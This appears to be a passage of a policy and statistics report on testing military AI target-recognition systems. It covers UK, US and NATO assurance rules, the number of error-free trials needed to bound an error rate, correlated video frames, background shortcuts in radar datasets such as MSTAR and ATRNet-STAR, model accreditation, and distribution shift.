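| Total | 11 | 9 |

The software makes fewer errors in total but five times as many with ambulances. Other clauses offer some protection against this by requiring teams to identify everyone a system affects, including civilians, and to analyse data and models for unwanted bias that could cause harm. A team that did this properly would report errors with ambulances separately, although no clause requires this.

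The directive also requires a hazard analysis, and teams must include the risks specific to AI in the safety case for the whole system. A safety case is a type of assurance case, a structured justification for trusting a system in a stated use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the three parts of a safety case as claims, evidence and an argument that connects them.

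For target recognition, the claim might be that in daylight over farmland, at a threshold of 0.8, the software misidentifies at most 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as launchers. The evidence would be test results. The argument would explain why the test images resemble what the unit will see, and cases often fail at this step. If the testers photographed vehicles from 500 metres but the drone will fly at 2,000, even accurate measurements would not support the claim, because vehicles look much smaller from the greater height. According to the paper, a case with no sound argument gives only "the appearance of assurance".

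JSP 936 calls for much the same reasoning. Teams should show the performance they measured and how much of the operating conditions their tests covered. They must test at the edges of those conditions and demonstrate that the software behaves safely outside them. Safe behaviour might mean reporting "unknown" for an unfamiliar vehicle.

### Separate data and changes in use

The British directive divides data into three sets. Developers fit the model to the training data and use the "test data" to decide when it has learned enough. A separate team then checks the finished model on "verification data", the British name for an independent test set. The three sets must stay separate, and the team should, where possible, collect the verification data separately instead of splitting one collection three ways. Splitting is cheaper, but it can put near-copies of the training pictures into the verification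 data. The directive does not require the verification team to come from outside the developer's organisation.

It also recommends training a model on extra examples of rare classes, which could help it recognise ambulances. But if testers use the same mix of classes, the precision they measure will be higher than the model's precision in the field.

JSP 936 is stricter than the US directive on changes in use, because it requires any updated model to be tested on its old abilities as well as its new ones. Retraining a model on pictures of a new launcher can make it worse at recognising trucks it used to get right, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A substantial change to the hardware also requires proof that performance has not fallen. A change requires a new ethical risk assessment and approval only if it alters the overall risk.

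After deployment, units must monitor both the software's performance and whether conditions still match those of the tests. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the right level of authority has reviewed it. The monitoring requirement is weak because units only have to monitor "at an appropriate rate". Monitoring also requires someone to find out what each reported object really was, which may be impossible behind enemy lines.

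### From the directive to working tests

The UK Ministry of Defence called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools needed to carry it out did not yet exist. A year later, it described its progress as "at a formative stage". The senior officers all identified the shortage of qualified staff as the biggest difficulty. The shortage matters more under the British system than it would under a fixed limit, because risk owners have to understand the statistics to judge each case on its merits.

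CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that the duties to monitor models and to re-examine modified ones have not yet become concrete contract terms. A unit may therefore discover that its software is getting worse but have no contractual right to the data it needs to find out why. Since April 2026, a purchasing route for software and AI has aimed to take three months, whereas contracts above £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average.

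The UK Ministry of Defence is addressing the testing bottleneck with the AI Model Arena, a platform that can compare up to 100 suppliers' models at once. It measures performance, reliability, robustness and security, according to the ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (November 2025). Fuller tests are supposed to follow before deployment. In September 2026 the ministry opened a competition on the platform for software that detects military objects from autonomous drones in a swarm. According to the ministry's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026), suppliers had less than four weeks for the first stage, and those who went on to the second would work with "increasingly representative data".

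Running every model on the same task is a better way to compare them than reading suppliers' brochures. But the top-ranked model of 100 may still be too poor to use. Suppliers also receive feedback on their results, so if the ministry kept reusing the same images, those images would gradually stop being an independent test. CSIS describes the arena as a pilot, with no defined way to use its results in checks after deployment.

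### How the rules compare

| | United States | NATO | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a general error limit? | No | No | No |
| Who sets the limit for a system? | The programme, in its specification | Member states, for their own forces | The project; risk owners judge the evidence |
| Are the testers independent? | Service test agencies, with an independent office for listed programmes | Leaders of NATO's own projects assess themselves | A separate verification team, not necessarily from outside |
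| Who sees the results? | Congress gets notices of waivers and a yearly report on approved lethal autonomous weapons | The board shares good practice among members | The public gets a report on governance, without error rates |

The last row limits what anyone can learn from the others. Two governments may both call a system reliable even if one accepts a false-positive rate ten times higher than the other's, and outsiders cannot tell. Britain's method for rating risks is also partly unpublished. *Supporting Resources*, a companion to a set of training cards on military AI ethics, lists the risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 of JSP 936 as unavailable to the public. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, though, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

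Before British forces use AI from another country, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets UK policy. This requirement protects against a partner's lower standards, but it means an ally's certificate is not enough by itself.

Israel, China, Russia and Ukraine are outside NATO, and too little is public about their test rules to include them in the same table. Ukraine has a joint programme with NATO, launched in November 2025 and worth up to €50 million. NATO describes it as a way to develop technology for urgent battlefield needs and mentions no common test standard.

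## How many tests are needed to support an error rate

American and British rules leave each project to set its own error limit and to show, with enough confidence, that the software stays below it. A low measured error rate is not enough by itself, because a model can avoid errors in a test by luck. If testers show a model 50 ambulances and it mistakes none of them for launchers, its measured error rate is 0%, but a model that misidentifies one ambulance in 20 would have about an 8% chance of the same result. Testers therefore calculate a confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. For 50 ambulances and no errors, the 95% bound is 5.8%.

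### The zero-error rule

The calculation treats each ambulance as an independent trial. Every trial has the same chance p of an error, and the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that a single trial goes right is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials all go right is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p at which an error-free test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

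Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small error rates, the bound is roughly 3/n.

To support a claim that an error rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without an error. To support a claim that it is below 0.1%, they need 2,995. In the earlier scene with 10 launchers among 10,000 objects, the software needed a false-positive rate of 0.01% to reach 90% precision. To support that rate, testers would have to show the software 29,956 non-targets and get no false reports.

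A 95% bound of 1% means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. Testers who want to lower the 5% limit to 1% need 459 error-free trials instead of 299.

If the plan allows one error, testers add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

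For a limit of 1%, n is now 473. Testers have to choose this plan before they start. If they run 299 trials, see an error, then run another 299 and report only the second set, a system with a 1% error rate gets two attempts, and its chance of passing almost doubles to 9.75%.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a model can do well on its test cases by chance, because they cover so few of the possible inputs. It therefore recommends checking why a model gives its answers as well as counting the correct ones. A model that recognises launchers by the concrete pad they stand on could pass all 299 trials if every launcher in the test stood on such a pad.

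### Accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one

With any pass mark, testers risk accepting a system that is too poor or rejecting one that is good enough. The 299-trial plan controls only the first risk. A model with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error and failing.

| Number of trials | Errors allowed | Chance of accepting a system with a 1% error rate | Chance of rejecting a system with a 0.1% error rate |
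|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 3% |

To control both risks, planners choose an error rate to reject and a lower one to accept. They then set limits on how often the test may pass a bad system or fail a good one, and find the smallest test that meets both limits. For example, to accept a system with a 1% error rate at most 5% of the time and reject one with a 0.1% error rate at most 10% of the time, they need 473 trials with one error allowed.

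A test needs many more trials when the two error rates are close together. To distinguish a 0.5% system from a 1% system with the same risks, planners need about 2,500 trials and can allow up to 17 errors. A developer whose model is only slightly better than the limit therefore has reason to want a long test, while a developer with a poor model may do better with a short test and a lenient pass mark. Planners can calculate the trials and risks each choice involves, but officials must decide which error rate is acceptable.

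### Sixty sets of conditions

These figures are for one error rate in one set of conditions. Suppose testers want to make a separate claim for each of 5 target types in 4 kinds of weather from 3 viewing angles. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, so at 299 error-free trials each, they need 17,940 trials.

It could instead spread 299 trials evenly over the 60 cells and claim only that the average error rate is below 1%. Each cell would then get about five trials, and even if all five were correct, the 95% upper bound on that cell's error rate would be 45%. A low average can also hide a high error rate in one cell. A model that is wrong half the time in one cell, such as launchers in snow seen from a low angle, and never wrong elsewhere has an average error rate of 0.83%.

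A zero-error pass mark becomes unreasonable when testers apply it to every cell. A model with an error rate of 0.1% in all 60 cells would make about 18 errors in 17,940 trials and would probably fail in 15 or 16 cells. To test each cell fairly, planners have to allow some errors, which requires even more trials.

Few programmes could run so many live tests. Most test campaigns at US facilities for electronic warfare equipment last a few weeks and produce "just a couple thousand runs", according to *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024), a report for the Pentagon's operational test office. Tests with operators are smaller still, because people can work through only a few cases, as *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) points out. Stored images are cheaper, but *A Framework for the Assurance of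 AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cells by using a list of combinations in which every pair of settings appears at least once. With 5 target types, 4 kinds of weather and 3 angles, 20 of the 60 combinations are enough to cover every pair. At 299 trials per combination, the total falls from 17,940 trials to 5,980. The reduction is much larger when there are many conditions, because the length of the list grows only with the logarithm of their number. Ten conditions with three settings each produce 59,049 combinations, but a list of about 15 can cover all the pairs.

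A short list of tests that covers every pair of conditions works if errors come from one condition or from two acting together. If the model fails only on launchers in snow from a low angle, the list may leave out that combination. Short lists also make causes hard to separate. If most of the snow images come from a low angle, testers may not be able to tell whether the snow or the angle caused an error, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

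Combinatorial testing came from ordinary software testing, where a fault triggered by two settings usually appears every time those settings are combined. A recognition model may identify one launcher in snow correctly and get the next one wrong, so testing each pair of conditions once is not enough to support an error rate. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman (2025) instead apply the method to locating a model's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which testers know how the model performs.

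Testers can also drop conditions that they find make no difference. Researchers developed a way to identify such conditions for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in surveillance imagery, and first tried it on restricted radar data. Freeman and Kerr describe a later trial on RarePlanes, a public collection of satellite images of aircraft. The team trained 31 small detection models, leaving one setting of one condition, such as a particular season, out of each model's training data. It then compared how the models did on images with and without the missing setting.

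Leaving an image resolution, a type of landscape or an hour of the day out of the training data had a statistically significant effect on precision and recall. Leaving out a season significantly affected only recall. A random label added as a control had no significant effect, and the report lists none for viewing angle. If viewing angle had no effect on a launcher detector, testers could merge the three angles and cut 60 cells to 20. But an effect too small to detect with 31 models of one small design may still matter to a larger design. The approach also takes a lot of training, because each setting needs its own model, and testing pairs of settings would need far more models.

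### Borrowing evidence

A pooled statistical model uses trials in one cell to help estimate the error rates in others. For example, a trial with a truck in fog also helps estimate the effect of fog on launchers. In a simple version, the log odds of an error equal a baseline plus one adjustment each for target type, weather and angle, so testers estimate 10 numbers instead of 60 rates. As a rough guide, about 3,000 trials could give as much precision per cell as 17,940 trials analysed separately by cell.

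For this saving, testers have to assume that the separate adjustments can be added together. If snow and a low angle together are far worse than their separate effects suggest, the model will spread those errors over other cells and underestimate the error rate for that combination. Testers can add a term for the combination, but they need more trials to estimate it. They also need some errors to fit the model, because an error-free test doesn't show which conditions make errors more likely.

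Testers can also pool evidence from different stages of testing. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) reports work on Bayesian methods that combine results from contractors, developmental tests, simulations, live fire tests and operational tests. In the usual Bayesian method, testers start with a guess at the success rate and decide how many trials that guess should count as. They then add each new success or failure to the count.

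The weight given to earlier evidence greatly changes the number of trials needed. With no earlier evidence, a common version of the method needs 298 error-free trials to support an error rate "below 1%", almost the same as the zero-error rule. If testers treat a simulation as worth 200 error-free field trials, they need only 98 more. But if the simulation was misleading and the true error rate is 1%, the system has a 37% chance of passing those 98 trials, compared with 5% for the full 298.

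### Stopping early and choosing hard cases

A sequential test has no fixed length. Testers check the running total after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the system. For the same two error rates as before, 1% and 0.1%, with target risks of 5% for accepting the bad system and 10% for rejecting the good one, a standard plan accepts the system after 320 trials without an error. One error postpones acceptance to trial 575. The plan rejects the system if the first error occurs within the first six trials or the second within the first 262.

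A system with a 0.1% error rate would need about 390 trials on average, and one with a 1% rate about 210, compared with 473 in the fixed plan. But testers have to run the trials in random order. If they run all the summer trials first, they may accept the system before testing it in snow. They also have to keep the model unchanged throughout.

Testers can save trials by choosing the images most likely to cause errors, which finds faults quickly but can ruin an estimate of the error rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, which compared 15 ways to choose 50 to 200 test inputs from a larger collection. The classification tasks involved handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps, so the exact figures may not apply to military imagery.

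In those tasks, the best method for finding faults used the model's internals to choose inputs that resembled training examples of the wrong class. Out of an average of 125 inputs, it found about 105 errors, while random choice found about 16. But the model's accuracy on the inputs it chose differed from the model's real accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. With random choice, the average difference was 1.97 points, the lowest of all the methods.

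Testers can correct for choosing hard cases more often if they know each input's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Weighting cannot correct for a method that takes only the most suspicious inputs, because the rest have no chance of selection. The safest plan is to keep one set of hard cases for finding faults and a separate random sample for bounding the error rate.

### Why video frames are not independent trials

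A drone can record 10,000 frames in a few minutes, but errors tend to repeat from one frame to the next, so the frames count as far fewer than 10,000 independent trials.

Suppose the 10,000 frames come from 50 passes of 200 frames each. Statisticians measure how alike the results within a pass are with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if every frame in a pass gives the same result. With m frames per pass, the number of independent trials that the frames are worth is:

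total frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 10,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.5), or about 100. If the model made no errors, a tester who treated all 10,000 frames as independent would report an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate. The correct bound is about 3%.

Recording more frames per pass hardly helps. At twice the frame rate, the same 50 passes produce 20,000 frames, which are still equivalent to only about 100 independent trials. If the testers instead fly 100 passes of 100 frames each, the total is still 10,000 frames, but they are equivalent to about 198 trials. The passes also have to differ from one another. Fifty flights over the same three launchers provide much more evidence about those three than about a launcher with different paint or a different net.

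The correlation is hard to measure when errors are rare. An error-free test cannot show whether errors would have come one at a time or in long runs. The cautious choice is to count each pass as one trial, which gives 50 trials and a bound of 5.8%, the same as for the 50 ambulances.

### Whether access to the model reduces the number of tests

In most tests, evaluators treat the model as a black box, supplying images and recording its answers. That is enough to apply the zero-error rule, which requires 299 trials whether or not the evaluators have the model's code. Evaluators with access to the model and its training data might be able to justify fewer trials, for example by checking which conditions the data covers.

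*Incubator Report* (Beling, Freeman and Panchal, 2022) summarises a project by Virginia Tech, Purdue and the University of Virginia to learn how much testing could be saved by access to a system's model, training data, algorithm and design files. In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, Freeman and Wach (2023) hypothesise that access to the model reduces the number of samples needed, that access to the training data and algorithm reduces it further, and that access to the system's design files reduces it further still. If so, a defence ministry could compare the price of this access with the price of the tests it replaces.

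The researchers built a test bed around the drone in Silverfish, a hypothetical system of networked ground munitions. In one task, they used video of a football match, with the two teams representing friends and enemies, and compared the original video with a blurred copy. In another, small vehicles were friends and large ones were enemies, and the researchers flew a cheap drone and one with a better camera. They wanted to use results from cheap tests to predict how the final system would perform.

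The prediction depends on how closely the two systems' results match. In an invented example, the cheap drone finds 80% of targets, and the final system finds 95% of those and 60% of the ones the drone misses. The final system's recall is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%. Testers can estimate the 95% and 60% figures only by running both systems on the same targets, and they need enough of these expensive paired trials to estimate both precisely.

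Freeman and Wach did not compare the number of tests needed with and without access, and they left the experiment that would vary the testers' knowledge for future work. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, used a similar test bed and did not make this comparison either. The training data for their vehicle detector was public, but there was too much of it for the team to look through in the time they had. A contract that provides the data is therefore of limited use unless the testers also have the tools and staff to analyse it.

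The evidence is better that access to a model's training data and internal signals helps testers find faults. In Zhang and colleagues' classification tasks, the best fault-finding method needed both. But choosing tests at random, which needs no access, estimated accuracy better on average than four methods designed for that purpose. Freeman and Kerr found that models performed more erratically on combinations of conditions missing from their training data. Testers who can see the training data can therefore run more trials on those combinations. This improves the choice of trials but doesn't show that fewer would be enough.

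Access to the model also allows mathematical proof, which can replace trials for some properties. One obstacle is size. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, while computer vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters. Another obstacle is defining what to prove. Engineers can try to prove that a slight change in brightness will never change the model's label for a given image from "ambulance" to "launcher". To prove that the model recognises ambulances in general, they would need a mathematical definition of what an ambulance looks like. Nobody can write one, which is why engineers use machine learning for this task.

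### What the trials were drawn from

An error-rate bound applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Testers can count old trials towards a retrained version only if they assume that the two versions are alike, and the Department of Defense warns that nobody can generally predict how much retraining will change performance.

The bound also applies only to the population the testers sampled. If they photograph 299 randomly chosen ambulances from one country's fleet in June and see no errors, they can claim an error rate below 1% for that fleet in June. Testing another 3,000 ambulances from that fleet the same month could bring the bound below 0.1%, but it still would not cover the fleet in snow or a neighboring country's ambulances.

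## Tests on stored images

Testers who use stored images can sample only from what somebody chose to record and keep. A computer can run a model over 10,000 stored images in minutes and repeat the identical test on the next version. But a model can score well by learning something about the collection instead of the vehicles in it, and testers cannot detect this from the score alone.

### Building a collection

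In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how they built a collection of radar images at China's National University of Defense Technology. The images show 40 types of civilian vehicle and were made with synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes of radio pulses from a moving aircraft into a picture and so works at night and through cloud. The team hired a company to collect and label the images. A drone carried the radar around vehicles in five kinds of scene, from bare soil to a city, at heights of 120 to 400 metres. Most flights took place between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain. The project took a year and a half.

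A test collection also needs the true identity of every object. Because the project had placed the vehicles, the annotators could draw and label their boxes using placement records and ordinary photographs. This is far more reliable than judging from the radar image, in which a truck appears as a cluster of bright points. Testers don't have placement records for an enemy's launchers, so those labels usually depend on analysts' judgement.

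Labelling images is expensive. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, planned a call for data labelling worth more than $700 million, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). The National Academies want labellers to be trained in both the tools and the kind of data they label.

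Labelling can also change what the test measures. In ATRNet-STAR, trees and buildings hid some vehicles so thoroughly that annotators could not label them. Those vehicles are probably the hardest to recognise, so recall measured on the labelled vehicles will be higher than recall on all the vehicles present.

### Four datasets and their uses

Once the labels exist, somebody has to divide the images. The Department of Defense's testing manual describes four datasets:

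| Dataset | Contents | Permitted use | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real images, synthetic images or both | Fitting the model, never judging its operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | Images from the same population as the training data | Checking how well the model learns and tuning its settings | Yes |
| Test | Images that may come from the same population again | Measuring what the finished model can and cannot do | Yes, shared with the testers |
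| Independent test | Realistic scenarios, with both familiar and new conditions and some faulty inputs | Judging operational performance | No |

Sharing the test set with developers ensures that they and the testers measure the model in the same way, but it also lets a developer pick a version that scored well by luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that all have a true accuracy of 90% and tests each on the same 1,000 shared images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 91.8%. Testing the chosen version on images the developer has never seen removes this advantage.

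To keep the independent set separate, the programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent", who helps to build and maintain the test data, and the test organisations then withhold the data from developers. According to the manual, the independent set is expected to grow over time, which also makes it harder for a developer to work out its contents from repeated results.

The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three, but the manual's glossary does not define an instance. Two pictures of the same truck taken a second apart are different images, so a programme could put one in the independent set and the other in another set and claim to comply. The manual also allows the independent set to consist entirely of synthetic images, as long as it is operationally representative. That condition is hard to meet with simulated radar images, which, according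 to Liu and colleagues, differ from measured ones in background, noise and how vehicles reflect the pulses.

### MSTAR and the 99% score

The best-known public image collection is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. The usual version has ten classes of vehicle: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), two personnel carriers (BTR-60 and BTR-70), an infantry fighting vehicle (BMP-2), a scout car (BRDM-2), a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun vehicle (ZSU-23-4), a military truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7).

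Under its "standard operating condition", researchers train a model on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17° and test it on 3,203 taken at 15°. The harder "extended operating conditions" include much steeper angles, different versions of a vehicle, added noise and partly hidden targets. Liu and colleagues count more than 50 such set-ups in the literature. Tests at steeper angles cover fewer types of vehicle because the public images at those angles lack some of the classes.

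Networks have scored about 99% on the standard test for several years. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared methods under both kinds of condition in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) and pointed to weaknesses in the MSTAR dataset. More than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, according to Liu and colleagues, and *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) calls it a standard benchmark.

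The test is easier than its size suggests because its 3,203 images show only 14 vehicles, and the training images show the same 14 from an angle 2° steeper. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that MSTAR has three variants each of the BMP-2 and the T-72, with small differences such as side skirts. The other eight classes have one vehicle each. If results for the same vehicle had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for repeated video frames would make the whole test set equivalent to about 28 independent trials.

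The standard test also covers only part of target recognition. Each image is a small crop with one vehicle in the middle, and the model only has to choose which of ten classes it belongs to. The 99% is therefore accuracy on vehicles that somebody has already found. The test doesn't measure how often the model reports a target on empty ground or mistakes some other vehicle for one of the ten.

### What the model saw besides the vehicle

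Radar engineers call the echoes from the ground around a target "clutter". In MSTAR, clutter helps a model tell a T-72 from a T-62, though it should not. Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored high because the training and test images shared clutter (recounted in Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*).

Shaya repeated the check with a modern network. In each 128 × 128 pixel MSTAR image, he set the central 96 × 96 pixels to zero, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. He trained and tested the network on these frames, and it still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only a central square containing the vehicle scored 98.5%.

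This experiment shows what a network can learn from the background. In an earlier one, which Shaya also cites, Belloni and colleagues tested what a normally trained network uses. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the clutter, and to 27% when they removed the vehicle. The blanked areas may have caused some of each drop, since the network had never seen any in training. But the drops are so similar that the clutter must have mattered a great deal.

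Part of the explanation is how the radar team collected the images. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) points out that all the images of one class often have the same background, so the model can learn to recognise the ground where the T-72 stood. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) adds that the brightness of the vehicles relative to the ground follows a similar pattern in the training and test sets. Correcting for brightness reduced the model's use of background clutter, but large models still learned from the clutter's texture.

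### Newer collections

ATRNet-STAR was meant to replace MSTAR. It has more types of vehicle and more scenes, and its vehicles are not always centered in the image. Shaya ran the same checks on its standard test, using fewer than half of the available training images. He also tried SARATR-X, a network its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds, to see whether this training would make it rely more on the vehicle.

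| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle types | 10 military | 40 civilian |
| Test images | 3,203 | 29,284 |
| Accuracy on whole images | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy with the vehicle removed | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy with only the vehicle visible | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| SARATR-X on whole images | 99.1% | 91.3% |
| SARATR-X with the vehicle removed | 79.2% | 67.5% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

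More scenes did not remove the problem. With 40 classes, 63.3% is about 25 times the rate for guessing. The position of the blank square explains very little of that score, because a network that saw only the position scored 5.2%. SARATR-X scored higher than the ordinary network when the vehicle was missing, although their scores on whole images were almost the same.

The main source of error appears when the background changes. On a second official test, which used scenes that were not in the training data, the ordinary network's accuracy was 22.8% on whole images, 30.8% with the background hidden, and only 6.9% with the vehicle removed. That last score also rules out the idea that the network had mostly relied on the tip of a shadow extending beyond the blank square, since a vehicle still casts a shadow in a new scene.

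A smaller Chinese collection, FAST-Vehicle, is closer to military use. It has nine classes recorded at a resolution of 0.1 metres, compared with 0.3 for MSTAR, according to *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025). The radar flew in March and July 2022, so researchers can train a model on one month and test it on the other. But one class is the T-34-85, a Second World War tank, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model can recognise the vehicles an army would meet today.

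### How a good score can mislead

Background is hard to keep out of a test partly because so many images are nearly the same. ATRNet-STAR's radar recorded each view in four polarisations, which are combinations of the directions in which the radio waves vibrate when sent and received. Each version became a separate image, as the count for the sandstone scene shows: 40 vehicle types × 12 directions × 4 depression angles × 2 radar bands × 4 polarisations = 15,360, the number of images in that scene.

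The standard test randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing. The chance that all three near-copies of a test image also land in the test set is 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 97% of test images therefore have at least one near-copy in the full training set, showing the same vehicle on the same spot from the same angle. Liu and colleagues got 96.0% with the full training set, more than five points above Shaya's result with the smaller one. Extra data alone could explain the gain, but the smaller set also contained fewer near-copies, and neither study separated the two effects. Assigning whole flights or whole vehicles to one set or the other is safer.

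Duplicates can also make a collection look larger than it is. Liu and colleagues give a total of 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that the total includes each one twice, in two map projections.

Wrong labels can push the measured error rate in either direction. Suppose a programme has to show a false-positive rate below 0.01%, which requires testing 29,956 non-targets with no false reports. If one in 10,000 of the objects labelled as trucks is really a launcher, even a perfect model has only about a 5% chance of passing, because it will probably report a launcher that is labelled as a truck. Testers can fix this by rechecking every apparent error, but they also need to recheck a random sample of the apparent successes. If they recheck only the errors, they will miss trucks that were mislabelled as launchers and that the model also reports as launchers, and each correction can only improve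 the score.

When the same people label the training and test images, the model and the test labels are likely to share errors, because the model learns the labelers' habits. Labels from outside records can also be wrong. For example, researchers can take ship labels from tracking systems, and Liu and colleagues describe wrong labels as a significant challenge in collections of ship images.

A test with few civilian vehicles gives little evidence of how often a system mistakes such vehicles for targets, which is the error that matters most under the law of war. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016), a thesis on recognition methods, lists "confuser vehicles" among the real-world difficulties for recognition systems. These are vehicles that resemble a target but are outside the target classes. The closest MSTAR comes to a civilian vehicle is a bulldozer. It has no cars,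 buses or ambulances, so even a perfect score on it would leave the false-positive rate for ambulances unknown.

ATRNet-STAR has the opposite gap, with 40 civilian vehicle types and no military ones. Merging the two collections would not solve this, because they come from different radars, countries and decades. A model could separate tanks from buses by image sharpness and score almost perfectly. To measure how often a model confuses military and civilian vehicles, a team has to record launchers and civilian lorries on the same ground with the same radar.

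Even when the images and labels are sound, average accuracy can hide very poor performance on some target types. Shaya trained a network on radar images of 40 vehicle types taken at 15° and 60°, but left out the 60° images of ten types. When he tested it at 60°, it recognised the other 30 types 68.6% of the time and these ten only 9.0% of the time. The average across all 40 types, counted equally, is about 54%.

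The network had learned that an image taken at 60° must show one of the 30 types with training images at that angle. It labeled 89.5% of the images of the other ten types as one of those 30. When no type had training images at 60°, accuracy was 22.4%, so adding 60° images for most types made the results worse for the ones left out. The same could happen to an army that has many images of launchers from a drone's usual angle but few of ambulances. Because the angle of each image is known, Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst if any of the possible vehicles has no library images from a similar angle.

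### Accrediting a model

A buyer who sees only a final score cannot detect most of these faults. In September 2024, NGA announced a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM, that examines how a programme develops and tests its model (NGA, 2024). NGA lists the scheme among the responsibilities of its chief AI officer. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), it covers generative AI as well as ordinary image recognition, so it extends to models that the Department of Defense's testing manual excludes.

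Examining procedures is a sensible way to look for near-copies and reused test images but, like NATO's planned process standard, it does not guarantee a low error rate. NGA's launch announcement gives no pass mark, list of criteria or requirement to publish error rates. NGA is also less independent when it accredits a model for Project Maven, whose AI development it manages, than when it accredits a model that a company brings to it.

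By May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day accreditation process, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accredited companies could have an advantage in competing for government contracts, because buyers would treat their models as vetted for operational use. This makes the missing details more important, since a contracting officer needs to know which images were used for accreditation. A model accredited for finding aircraft on airfields in satellite images might never have been tested on launchers seen from a drone.

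## What happens when conditions change

A model that performs well on satellite images of airfields may later have to find launchers in video from a drone. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in service. It can multiply the error rate, and the model's confidence scores often don't reflect the increase.

### Kinds of change

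| What changes | Military example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or viewing angle | Developers used oblique images from a drone, and the unit has near-vertical ones from a satellite | Recall falls, and false reports may rise |
| Weather or terrain | The training images show summer farmland, and the unit fights in snow | Recall falls, and false reports may rise |
| Mix of objects | Most vehicles in the test were military, and most in the town are civilian | Precision falls, even if the error rate for each class stays the same |
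| Vehicle types | The enemy fields a launcher that the training data did not include | The software misses it or gives it a familiar but wrong label |
| Deliberate deception | The enemy uses decoys, camouflage or altered markings | Errors rise where they help the enemy |

A new sensor, angle, season or landscape changes how vehicles look without changing what they are. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this covariate shift and gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. Snow has caused this problem for Project Maven. The force's own equipment can also cause it, for instance when a camera starts to blur or vibrates on a worn mounting.

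Hodge and colleagues distinguish two situations that call for different safeguards. In the first, a system leaves its operating domain, the range of conditions for which its developers claim it is safe. A munition approved only for summer leaves its domain when snow falls, and a unit can learn that from a weather report. In the second, a system stays inside its domain but meets conditions that the training data barely covered. If the domain includes snow and nets but the training data had only a few launchers under nets in snow, the unit cannot learn about that gap from a weather report.

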